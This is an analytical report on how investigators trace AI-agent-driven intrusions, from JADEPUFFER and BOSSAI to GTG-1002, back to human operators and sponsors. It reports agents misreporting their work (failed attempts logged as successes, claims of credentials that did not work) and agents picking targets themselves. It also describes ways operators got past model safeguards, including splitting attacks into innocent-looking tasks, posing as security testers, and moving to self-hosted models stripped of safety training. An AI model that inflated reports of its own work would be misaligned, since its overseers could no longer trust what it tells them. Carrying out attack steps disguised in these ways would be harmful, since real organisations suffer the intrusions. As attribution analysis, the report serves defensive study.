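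The experiment assumed that the intruder was an agent, so these figures do not measure how well the decoys distinguish agents from people. A person who pasted a chatbot's text into the form would leave the same stylistic traces as an agent using that model. A login attempt with a password shortened exactly as a particular scaffold shortens it would be harder to attribute to a person. Even if investigators correctly identify the model and scaffold, many operators remain possible.

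### The ransom address

Clark's fourth line of evidence is much weaker. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address for payment that appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. A model could have learned the address from its training data and used it as if it were real. However, the address also belongs to a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. Its owner immediately moved every deposit elsewhere.

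Clark gives two explanations and does not choose between them. Either the model produced the address from memory, and the wallet belongs to someone unconnected with the attack who collects any payments, or the operator gave the agent the address of a wallet they control. The second would require a remarkable coincidence, because the operator would have to own the wallet that the documentation uses as its example. Bitcoin software calculates an address from a wallet's cryptographic data, so two people have practically no chance of arriving at the same one.

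The first explanation therefore seems more likely, but it shows only that a model probably wrote the note. A person could have pasted in a note from a chatbot without checking the address, or copied the example from the documentation. If the second explanation were right, the address would be a clue to the operator's identity but not to whether an agent was involved.

### What the signs amount to together

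Some of the four lines of evidence have a common cause, although Clark calls them independent. If a model wrote the scripts and the ransom note, one would expect explanatory notes in the code, and an address from the documentation would be less surprising. Both are therefore evidence that a model wrote the text. The quick corrections and the response to planted text are instead evidence that whoever or whatever sent the commands was reading the results and acting on them.

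Clark adds that the intruder ran more than 600 distinct and purposeful commands or scripts "in a compressed window". The report doesn't say how long the window was, which makes the number harder to interpret. A script can send 600 commands in minutes, and a person with a chatbot could send them over several weeks. Without an agent, it would be very difficult to write 600 different commands in a short time that respond to earlier results.

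Together, these signs are good evidence that a model was writing the commands and receiving the results, with little or no human work in between, during at least part of the attack. Deliberate imitation is a poor explanation because, although a person could easily add comments to code or act on planted text, they could not keep making corrections at that pace without using an agent.

A person and an AI agent can carry out different parts of the same intrusion. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack, investigated by the security company Bitdefender, in which a person was at the keyboard for some parts and an agent ran others. Evidence that an agent corrected a login in 31 seconds therefore applies only to that phase, and investigators still have to ask who was acting in the rest.

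### The dispute over "end-to-end"

Sysdig's headline claim soon met objections. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reported that the agent "didn't accomplish every step". Clark acknowledged to CyberScoop that a human had set up the operation, provided the servers, chosen the victim and pointed the agent at it. The disagreement is partly about where an attack begins. Clark uses "end-to-end" for the steps from the break-in to the ransom note, and Sysdig saw no sign of a person in those steps. The phrase is wrong if the attack also includes preparation and choosing the target.

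Sysdig also lacked the best evidence of how much the operator had decided. It could not see the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from whoever deploys it. The operator might have used the prompt to set out the whole attack step by step, or only to tell the agent to make money from the server. Sysdig could not see how the operator had configured the agent either, including whether a person had to approve its commands.

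The origin of the database password is also unknown, according to Clark's report. The agent logged in with it, but Sysdig did not see the agent find it. CyberScoop says this indicates that a person had obtained the password in an earlier intrusion, but the operator could also have bought it or had an agent steal it. CyberScoop also says that the attack involved several models, citing keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. According to Clark's report, the agent was looking for these keys on the Langflow server, so they do not show which model it ran on.

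Outsiders could do little to settle these points. The Decoder's *jadepuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that neither the victim, the police nor any other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. These are reasons to want someone else to examine the full record, though not to dismiss the timestamps.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, raised another objection, quoted in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but other reports were using the name for the agent, and Walton worried that this would lead people to blame AI and forget the person directing it. Walton also thought the operator looked like an amateur, because they had let a model encrypt a system without making sure they would keep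 the key and had not supplied their own Bitcoin address.

Walton's inference about the operator's skill is weaker than the point about the name. The missing key and the strange address may be the agent's mistakes, which a skilled operator who paid little attention could have missed. The operator may not even have lost the key. The agent had been receiving the output of its other commands, so its records may have kept the key after the script displayed it. When an agent does the work, it is harder to infer the operator's skill or carelessness from the result.

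### The operator returns

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that an intruder came back to the same Langflow server after Sysdig published its report. This time the attack used ENCFORGE, a purpose-built ransomware program, instead of improvised scripts. ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models and their training data. Unlike the first attack's script, it protects its encryption keys in a way that lets the attacker recover them. Its operator could also label each run, and the labels suggest that the operator was tracking more than one target.

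There were again signs of an agent. When the intruder failed to download ENCFORGE, it looked for another way to get the program onto the underlying machine. It revised its scripts repeatedly and had a working method less than five and a half minutes after the failure. Most revisions came within about a minute of the previous one, but the last took 2 minutes and 24 seconds, long enough for a person to have helped. Clark also treats ENCFORGE's detailed help text as typical of agents, but this is weak evidence because many programs written by people have such text. It remains unclear whether a person or a model wrote ENCFORGE.

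Clark concluded that the same operator was behind both attacks mainly because the two ransom notes gave the same email address. Sysdig had published that address after the first attack, so someone else could have copied it, but a criminal who did so would have sent the victims' replies, and perhaps their money, to a rival. Both attacks also came from the same IP address, which another attacker could not have taken over just by reading about it.

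The fast corrections in both attacks are weaker evidence of a shared operator than these links, because another operator using a similar agent might have produced them too. Even with the links, Sysdig could say only that one operator was probably behind both attacks. After the first attack, Sysdig's researchers had found no overlap with any known criminal group or state, according to CyberScoop. They knew in detail how JADEPUFFER worked but had not identified the person who started the agent.

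## How investigators trace an agent to its operator

Several other investigators in 2026 got closer to an operator than Sysdig did, usually because the operator had left a server open to the internet. Such a server may contain configuration files, clock settings, stolen data and the instructions someone typed to the agent. Models can produce some of this material, so investigators have to consider whether a person or a model left each clue.

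### Comments in Russian

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on exploit_agent, an attack system built from several AI agents. Google's analysts found it on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen files. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security fix to identify the flaw, then wrote and ran an attack on it. The server also held victims' data, along with scripts for guessing passwords and planting hidden access points on websites. One script removed access points left by rival attackers.

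How much of this happened without people depends partly on how it is described. In September, Google said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). In November, it said attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described an attack that AI ran "end-to-end", with no human at any stage. Google's own phrase covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Somebody still had to connect the system to its models, and the operator left traces during that preparation.

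The main trace was a configuration file with comments in Russian. The system used several commercial and self-hosted models, and the file had a place for API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI provider. The comments described the keys as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)" and instructed the user to enter them "right here, not in the chat". Google inferred that the operators spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a state. Otto's account gives no level of confidence for the inference.

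A model could have written these Russian comments. The remark about the chat reads like a chatbot's advice to someone building the system with its help, since a model's reply might include a warning not to paste secret keys into the conversation. Models usually answer in the language of the question, so the remark would still be some evidence that the user wrote in Russian. But a model will also write Russian comments for an English speaker who asks for them, so an operator could plant this false flag with a one-sentence request. A developer may instead have written the remark for colleagues, with "the chat" meaning their group chat, which would point to several Russian speakers rather than one.

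Even if the comments are genuine, they show only the language of whoever prepared the file, and the operator may have got the system from someone else. Many people in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also speak Russian, as do emigrants elsewhere. Google was right not to infer a country from the language, let alone a government.

Instructions to an agent are better evidence of the operator's language than comments in the agent's code, because the operator usually has to write the instructions. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises the security company SOCRadar's investigation of an operator it calls BabidiGhost, who attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. The operator typed 1,801 orders to an agent over nine days in November and left the folder holding the records open to the internet. SOCRadar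 concluded that the operator spoke French.

The orders given to an agent may preserve spelling mistakes, regional expressions and when someone typed each one. They can also show how skilled the operator was. For example, BabidiGhost's agent stole an insurer's customer database, but the operator had trouble finding the files it produced. Investigators still have to check that a person wrote the orders, since in systems with several agents one model may be instructing another.

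### Clocks and working hours

The security company WithSecure (2026) had more kinds of evidence for its 28 May 2026 report on a group it calls GREYVIBE. The group had been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025. It appears to have used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram to make lures, write malware and prepare commands to run on victims' computers. People seem to have directed the work, so the intrusions were AI-assisted rather than AI-operated.

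WithSecure got its best view of GREYVIBE through design flaws in LegionRelay, a program the group used to control victims' computers. The flaws exposed part of the system behind the program, which let the researchers watch the group for an extended period, including what it did after breaking in. WithSecure thinks the group probably wrote LegionRelay with an AI model's help.

WithSecure concluded that GREYVIBE's developers and operators speak Russian and work roughly on Moscow time. The group's code had Russian comments throughout, and the control panels for its tools were in Russian. The group's own computers had Russian regional settings, and both they and its control servers were set to Moscow time. Members communicated in Russian and translated between Russian and Ukrainian. Over several months, they worked on victims' machines at times that matched a Moscow working day.

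Some of these clues are easier for a model to produce than others. A model could easily have written the comments. The group also seems to have used AI to configure its servers, so a model may have set the servers' clocks. The control panels are stronger evidence. A model can build a panel in any language, but people have to use it, and few would choose a language they read badly. The members' communications are stronger still, because people had to understand them to do their work. A group that expected researchers to be watching could have faked all of these clues, but it would have had to do so for months.

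The working hours reveal less about the operator's location than they seem to. Turkey, Belarus and Saudi Arabia share Moscow's time, three hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Ukraine does too in summer, and is an hour behind in winter. An operator anywhere who worked when Ukrainian victims were at their computers would therefore keep almost the same hours as one in Moscow. The pattern would be better evidence of the operator's location if the victims were in Japan, which is six hours ahead of Moscow.

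Working hours would be even harder to interpret in an AI-operated intrusion, because an agent can keep working while its operator sleeps. The times of the agent's commands might show only when the software was running. To learn when the operator was awake, investigators would need the times of the operator's instructions, which victims do not have.

### Whose interests and whose orders

WithSecure has high confidence that GREYVIBE's activities align with the interests of the Russian state. That judgement is about who benefits and does not establish that anyone in the Russian government gave orders. The evidence is mainly the group's choice of victims and what it took from them. For example, the group built websites for fake Ukrainian adult clubs and used fake female personas on Telegram, including in local dating channels, to lead men to the sites. The victims included Ukrainian combatants,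 and many were in Kharkiv. The sites installed spyware that could collect a phone's contacts, call logs, files and last known location.

WithSecure describes a campaign that pursued soldiers in one war for months. This sustained interest is among the hardest parts of its evidence to explain as a by-product of AI. A model can write a lure or create a picture of a woman who does not exist, but it is much less likely to have started and sustained this pursuit without instructions. The targeting fits Russian intelligence well, but it also fits volunteers who support Russia or criminals who hope to sell what they find.

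Other evidence did point to criminals. GREYVIBE uploaded test versions of its malware to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, where researchers could find them. It installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines. Early files had names such as "letsrollboyos" and "cuteuwu", which a model would be unlikely to produce unless asked for that style. The group also seems to have used a rare file-packaging tool that may be connected with the criminal group TrickBot.

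WithSecure has moderate confidence that GREYVIBE has ties to cybercrime, and low-to-moderate confidence that current or former criminals belong to it. It did not determine the group's relationship with the Russian state. A state-backed group may have absorbed the criminals, they may work independently on tasks the state gives them, or the criminals and the state may have formed a mixed team. WithSecure judged it unlikely, on the present evidence, that GREYVIBE was a continuation of UAC-0098, a cluster that probably included former TrickBot members. It found no definitive link to any known group.

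AI may be one reason such links are hard to find. WithSecure warns that a group that can keep rewriting its tools with a model's help will leave fewer stable features to compare, and it suggests that GREYVIBE may use AI partly to make such comparison harder. The group used four custom programs to disguise or load its malware, and replaced two of them within months.

### The BOSSAI server

Investigators learned much more about the operator of BOSSAI, a collection of 12 AI agents. Security company Acronis' *BOSSAI* (4 November 2026) describes a lone operator in Taiwan who attacked hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the agents collected data from, or gained access to, about ten organisations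 in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand.

The evidence came from the operator's own server, which was the base for the attacks, though Acronis at first took it for a badly configured development machine. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, stolen passwords and victims' data. Acronis was highly confident that the operator was one person in Hualien City, on Taiwan's east coast.

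Such a server may show investigators who asked for a set of records, which agent did the work and what the operator did next, whereas a victim sees only that someone requested the records. In this case, the server also showed that a person was coordinating the attack. The agents could not communicate with one another, so the operator copied output from one and pasted it into another. A command history alone would be weaker evidence that a person was involved, because agents also type commands.

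But investigators cannot rely on what agents write about their own work. A scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) adds that some agents recorded failed attempts as successes. An investigator who trusted these reports would count too many victims. The conversations are good evidence of what the operator wanted, but investigators have to use the stolen files or the victims' logs to check what the agents achieved.

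Acronis could not say whether the operator was working for anyone. It thought the aim was to break into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. But its report also describes the work as "persistent espionage campaigns", and The Hacker News filed the story under cyber espionage. Military targets and stolen government data would be consistent with espionage, but a criminal might also attack such targets and sell the data.

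### From the buyer to the hackers

Taiwanese police began with a suspect and worked back to a theft of emergency records. On 2 September 2026, police in Taoyuan, a city near Taipei, caught an unlicensed undertaker who had allegedly told bereaved families that the authorities had sent him. They wanted to know how he learned of deaths so quickly. According to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, investigators compared unusual connections to the emergency services' systems with records of internet use and other digital evidence, which led them to three men with technical backgrounds. The undertaker had also allegedly bought radios tuned to the fire service's channels.

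Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says three men ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad and had been attacking ambulance dispatch systems since April. They allegedly sold information about cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which could reach the families before their competitors did. Investigators searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan in mid-November. A court ordered two of the men detained, and prosecutors released the third on bail. According to 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團 入侵救護系統「即時搶屍」詐財不辦事* (2026), the hackers called themselves "bossjy", a name that resembles BOSSAI.

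If the allegations are right, the undertaker was what the Diamond Model calls the customer. The police started with the customer and worked back to the people who supplied the data. They didn't need to decide whether a person or a model had written a comment or a script, because the undertaker's visits to families were not an agent's output. This approach also produced evidence about the threat class. A sale to a funeral business points to ordinary crime, although ambulance records could also interest a foreign state planning for a war over Taiwan.

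The police and Acronis investigations support each other, since both involve a system called BOSSAI, a suspect or suspects connected to Hualien, and emergency records. The police began two months before Acronis published its report, so they did not start from it. But The Hacker News notes that Acronis did not say whether it had told the authorities, and its findings may have helped the police later. The two lines of evidence may therefore not be independent.

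Acronis described one operator, while the police identified three suspects. Both accounts could be right, because Acronis observed activity over 12 days and the police case covers more than half a year. One man may have run the server while others wrote software or dealt with buyers. Several people may also have shared one login, which would have made them look like a single user.

The two accounts also differ on the victims. Acronis documented the theft of dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, while the police say the men broke into systems belonging to the National Fire Agency and the Taoyuan fire department. Acronis saw the agents try to guess passwords on the national agency's login page but could not confirm that they got in. The men may have succeeded at another time or by another method. As Radar Digital points out, neither investigation shows that all three suspects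 took part in everything Acronis found, and no court has convicted them.

### Who picked the targets

In BOSSAI, the agents chose some of the victims themselves, a decision analysts often attribute to the operator. The operator had told them not to bother him. They passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it outside the scope of their task, although Acronis thought it might have been a lucrative target. In Thailand, the agents selected 489 possible targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. An analyst who saw only the Thai intrusions might look for an operator interested in Thai higher education, but the agents may have chosen those universities because they were easier to attack.

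exploit_agent looked for sites that had not yet installed a particular fix, so the software that victims were running must have influenced who was attacked. But Google's analysts also found signs of a special interest in French media, entertainment and education sites. Popular web applications run in every country, so the software alone does not easily explain why so many targets were French. Someone may have given the system a list of French sites, or a pilot version may have started with them for convenience. Neither explanation would help much in identifying the operator.

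Targets are better evidence of what an operator wanted when investigators can find the instruction that led to them. An order to collect the locations of soldiers in Kharkiv would reveal the operator's aim, while a list of addresses that an agent found by scanning the internet would mostly show which addresses were vulnerable. Without the instruction, investigators can look for effort beyond taking whatever is easy to reach, such as GREYVIBE's invented women and specially built websites.

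### Why a shared tool identifies nobody

In October 2026, TrendAI reported that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI against Japanese targets. CyberStrikeAI is one of several open-source frameworks, including ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, that let agents test a network for weaknesses. Security staff can use these frameworks to test their own systems, but intruders can download them too. Each supplies most of the scaffold, so a new operator has to add little more than a model and a target.

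Knowing which framework an intruder used narrows the search only if few people use it, because the likelihood ratio of that evidence approaches 1 as the framework spreads. Markovic reports that both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups are trying out these tools. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy.

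Chinese comments in a published tool do not identify the operator, because they come from the tool's author and everyone who downloads it gets them. The same goes for file names, default settings and the order in which the tool runs its checks. Japanese targets do not identify the operator either, because many states and criminal groups attack organisations in Japan. To trace CyberStrikeAI activity to an operator, investigators need something that does not come with the download, such as a rented server, a payment, an instruction or a change the operator made to the code.

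Changes to a common tool can help investigators identify an operator, because fewer people are likely to use the modified version. Riley describes an attacker who scanned organisations across Asia between late August and early October with a customised platform built on PentAGI. If the same changes turned up in another intrusion, they would be better evidence of a shared operator than the use of PentAGI alone. Google found that a group linked to China was building its own framework, probably for espionage. Even private code is not conclusive evidence, because two groups that asked the same model for similar features might get similar code.

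WithSecure's researchers first thought that only GREYVIBE used a program called PhantomRelay, but they then found it in other criminal activity that seemed unrelated, including a campaign in which callers deceived people over Microsoft Teams. They had to divide the program into three versions. GREYVIBE and the other criminals had both used the basic version, but the researchers had seen the features and servers of the other two only with GREYVIBE. They could no longer use the basic version to identify GREYVIBE, but it gave them reason to suspect that the group had ties to cybercrime.

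Open frameworks help defenders detect an attack. Google says that for now these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and they leave distinctive traffic and code behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) includes advice for organisations on defending against these tools. A defender who recognises ARTEX can guess its next step and block it, even without knowing who is running it.

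### How far each investigation got

The table lists the main clues in the four cases and how far they lead towards a responsible party.

| Case | Main clues | Conclusion | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Russian comments on an exposed server; French targets | Russian-speaking operators | A language, but no group or country |
| GREYVIBE | Russian panels and communications; Moscow hours; Ukrainian victims | High confidence of alignment with Russian state interests; moderate confidence of criminal ties | A newly named group; sponsor unknown |
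| BOSSAI | The operator's server, with agents' conversations and command history | High confidence of one person in Hualien City | A person and a city; police later identified three suspects |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | An open-source tool; Japanese targets | These two clues fit many attackers | A tool, but no operator |

Investigators got further with BOSSAI than with GREYVIBE because they had access to the operator's records and, for the police, to a buyer. The amount of AI in an intrusion does not explain these differences, since BOSSAI's agents did most of the hacking, while people did more of the work in GREYVIBE. None of the four investigations established that a state had ordered an intrusion.

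These cases probably make tracing look easier than it usually is. Investigators found exploit_agent, BOSSAI and BabidiGhost on exposed servers. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes another exposed server, from which an operator ran 66 operations in sixteen days. Researchers can study an operator this closely only if they find such a server, so operators who secure their machines are largely missing from the public record. But an exposed server does not always mean that a person was careless. Some of BOSSAI's agents built and maintained its infrastructure, and one of them may have left the server open.

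Operators who protect their own servers may still leave records with an AI provider. BOSSAI's operator used commercial models to build his infrastructure, but when he tried to use them to find or exploit weaknesses, he got refusals and repeated requests for proof that the work was legal. He then switched to self-hosted models with their safety training removed, where no one else logged his requests. The commercial providers may still have his earlier requests, including the refused ones, linked to an account. Anthropic used records of this kind to investigate a group it calls GTG-1002.

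## What AI providers' account records show

Besides the prompts and replies in its logs, an AI provider usually knows when each request arrived, how the customer paid and which internet addresses they logged in from. The table compares this with what a victim can see.

| | Victim | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | No | Yes |
| Account, payment and login details | No | Yes, but they may be false |
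| Commands run on the victim's systems | Yes, if it kept logs | Those the model wrote |
| Stolen data | Often | Only what reached the model |
| The operator's own machines | No | Only what the agent sent to the model |

The damage a provider can see depends on what passes through the model. If an agent searches a stolen database, the provider may log the results. But if the agent writes a script that copies the whole database to the operator's disk, the provider may have only the script. It may never learn whether the copying worked or what the operator did with the data.

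Login details can connect an account to a group before anyone has typed a prompt. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes four accounts opened by the group behind "Contagious Interview", a North Korean campaign that sends software developers fake job offers and malware. The group used IP addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to North Korea, so the attribution was only as reliable as those companies' reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned two of the accounts automatically, and the group abandoned the other two without using them.

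A provider can also match its model's output to files found elsewhere. In another of Anthropic's cases, malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code. Such a match links the malware to an account, although someone other than its holder may have been using the account.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. It named the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government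 agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

The operators built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for cybersecurity firms.

People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. People had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review.

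Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, with several operations per second, which is too fast for a person to have chosen each step. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a user.

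These records are better evidence of an agent than Sysdig had for JADEPUFFER, because Anthropic could see the requests. The percentage is harder to interpret because Anthropic does not say what it counted. In the two examples, people contributed only about 3% to 5% of the time. The rest of the human share may be other work, such as choosing targets, or Anthropic may have measured something other than time. Either way, the intrusions were AI-operated, though people made some of the most important decisions.

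Like BOSSAI's agents, Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

### The evidence for a Chinese sponsor

When it announced the case, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report states this as fact and gives no grounds for it. Anthropic published no IP addresses, domains, file fingerprints or account names. It did not say what language the operators used, when they worked or how they paid, and it did not link them to any group that other companies track.

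Some of the published details suggest that a state was involved. According to Anthropic, the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term work, though Anthropic does not describe the evidence for this. All of these details would fit several governments, not just China.

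Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators and no grounds for its attribution. Other companies therefore could not search their own records for the group, and nobody outside Anthropic could test the attribution. Many others repeated the attribution, including the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, but they relied on Anthropic, so the repetition adds no evidence. High confidence, as Sophos defines it, also requires good reporting from multiple sources. Anthropic names no source for the attribution and says it could see only how the group used Claude.

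Anthropic did not explain why it withheld some details, but there are good reasons to do so. Publishing account records could expose victims, disrupt a police investigation, reveal personal data (sometimes about people whose accounts were stolen) or help attackers correct their mistakes. Anthropic shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, and some of them may have been able to check its conclusion.

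But a company can describe the kinds of evidence it has without publishing an address. Anthropic had done this three months earlier, when it attributed a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases to a Chinese actor. It cited the attacker's methods, use of Chinese, and choice of targets that matched China's interests in South-East Asia. Readers can judge how strong this evidence is, though it does not prove that a state gave orders.

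Anthropic's claim that an agent did most of the work has much better published support than its claim about the sponsor. A provider has direct evidence of which account ran a session. It has no comparable evidence of a customer's relationship with a government, so it needs the same outside evidence as any other investigator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", without explaining whether the company had become less sure.

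### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes two criminal cases in which it did not have to identify a sponsor. In the first, which it calls GTG-2002, one operator used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed victims' finances to set the demands and drafted the ransom notes. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

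Each victim could tell from its ransom note that the motive was money. But Claude wrote different notes and tools for different victims, so only someone who could see the operator's activity would easily know that the same person had attacked them all. The records also contained the operator's other plans for making money, such as selling the stolen data to criminals or blackmailing individuals named in it.

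Anthropic did not name the operator or a country. The operator had given Claude a file of standing instructions, and Anthropic's reconstruction of it includes a request to communicate in Russian. Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners rather than publishing them. It later stressed that people were still "very much in the loop", so the operation falls somewhere between AI-assisted and AI-operated.

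In the second case, GTG-5004, a person based in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it on criminal forums from at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software $1,200. Anthropic published the seller's website and email address and examples of the advertisements, but did not explain how it knew the seller was in the UK.

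The account records suggested that the ransomware's seller could not write the encryption or fix complex faults without Claude. An analyst who had only the ransomware might have taken its author for an experienced programmer, because it used advanced methods to avoid detection. But a buyer who used it to attack a hospital would be a different operator and might not have a Claude account.

### More cautious attributions

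Anthropic gave more evidence for some of its attributions in September 2026. It described GTG-20006 as a Russian espionage actor and said its attribution was "consistent with public reporting" that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard. One operator spoke Russian and used a known online name. The targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. Anthropic also published indicators and noted that in July Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi. Other companies could compare these details with their own evidence.

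In another case, GTG-10007, Anthropic came close to identifying individuals but did not name a sponsor. It concluded that the operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of the material the operators collected matched state intelligence priorities. However, they carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China, which is unexpected for a group spying abroad for the Chinese government. They may have been working for a contractor, building a portfolio or doing several jobs at once. Anthropic knew far more about these operators than it published about those behind GTG-1002, but its conclusion about their sponsor was weaker than in the GTG-1002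 case.

Google often describes a group's connection to a country without saying that the state directed it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) summarises one such case from Google's September report, in which an "alleged China-linked espionage group" used Gemini, Google's model, to design a framework for automatically probing networks. Google disabled the assets involved while the group was still trying to build the framework. "China-linked" could describe a military unit, a contractor or a group whose relationship with the government is unclear. Google claims less with this term than it would with "Chinese state-sponsored", but readers also learn less from it.

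Google can draw on more than its own model's records. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on data from Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, which investigates intrusions for victims. If someone used Gemini to attack a Mandiant client, Google might be able to compare the client's logs with Gemini's. Providers that can see only their own model's records need the victim to give them something to search for, such as an address, a distinctive command or a canary (a signal planted for the agent to read).

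### When the account belongs to someone else

Even a correct match between an intrusion and an account can lead to the wrong person, since access to the account may have been stolen. According to Anthropic, stolen access to a model gives an attacker something to sell, computing at a customer's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under that customer's name.

GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, used only stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their suppliers. The actor gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and published a tool for looking up people affiliated with a political movement. The payment details would have led investigators to the keys' owners, who were also victims. But the hacktivist wrote the prompts, so Anthropic could study the language, targets and political aim in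 them. Stolen access can therefore hide an operator's name while leaving good evidence of the threat class.

The prompts may even reveal who stole the key. In a set of intrusions that Anthropic associates with the criminal collective ShinyHunters, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and to continue work on the attacker's own shop for stolen payment cards. The account was in the victim's name, but an investigator who read the sessions could connect them with the shop.

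When access is resold, one account may carry requests from many customers. Some resellers switch between stolen keys as each one reaches its limit, so a single intrusion may also be spread across several accounts. The reseller may be the only party that knows which customer sent which request, if it kept records.

Someone who buys access to a model through a reseller may not know which provider has the records of their sessions. Anthropic found that GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another company's model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. An investigator who believed the advertisement would ask Anthropic for records of sessions it never hosted.

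Intruders can also set up AI services in a victim's name. In a case from Google's September report, described by SecurityBrief US, an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud environment. The intruder then switched on AI services, rented computing power and requested a larger allowance of graphics processors. The company was paying for the models, so the billing records pointed to the company. The cloud provider's record of who had used the token and when the new services appeared would be better evidence.

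### Two providers and the Mexican government

The operator behind the break-ins at Mexican government bodies in the winter of 2025–26 divided the work between AI providers. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the operator's conversations with Claude exposed online. According to Claims Journal (2026), the operator stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit said the affected bodies included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility.

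In the water utility intrusion, Claude did much of the hands-on work, and the operator turned to OpenAI's models for more information when difficulties arose. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-generated scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude planned the intrusion and developed and deployed tools, while OpenAI's GPT models were used for analysis. Anthropic would therefore have records of many of the commands, and OpenAI would have records of some of the analysis behind them, but neither company could reconstruct the whole operation from its own logs.

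The companies' descriptions of what happened also differ. OpenAI told Claims Journal that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. Gambit said ChatGPT had advised on moving through networks, which credentials were needed and how likely the operation was to be detected. Both statements could be true if the models refused openly harmful requests but answered others that looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic acknowledged that the hacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, although Claude still refused some requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both banned the accounts involved.

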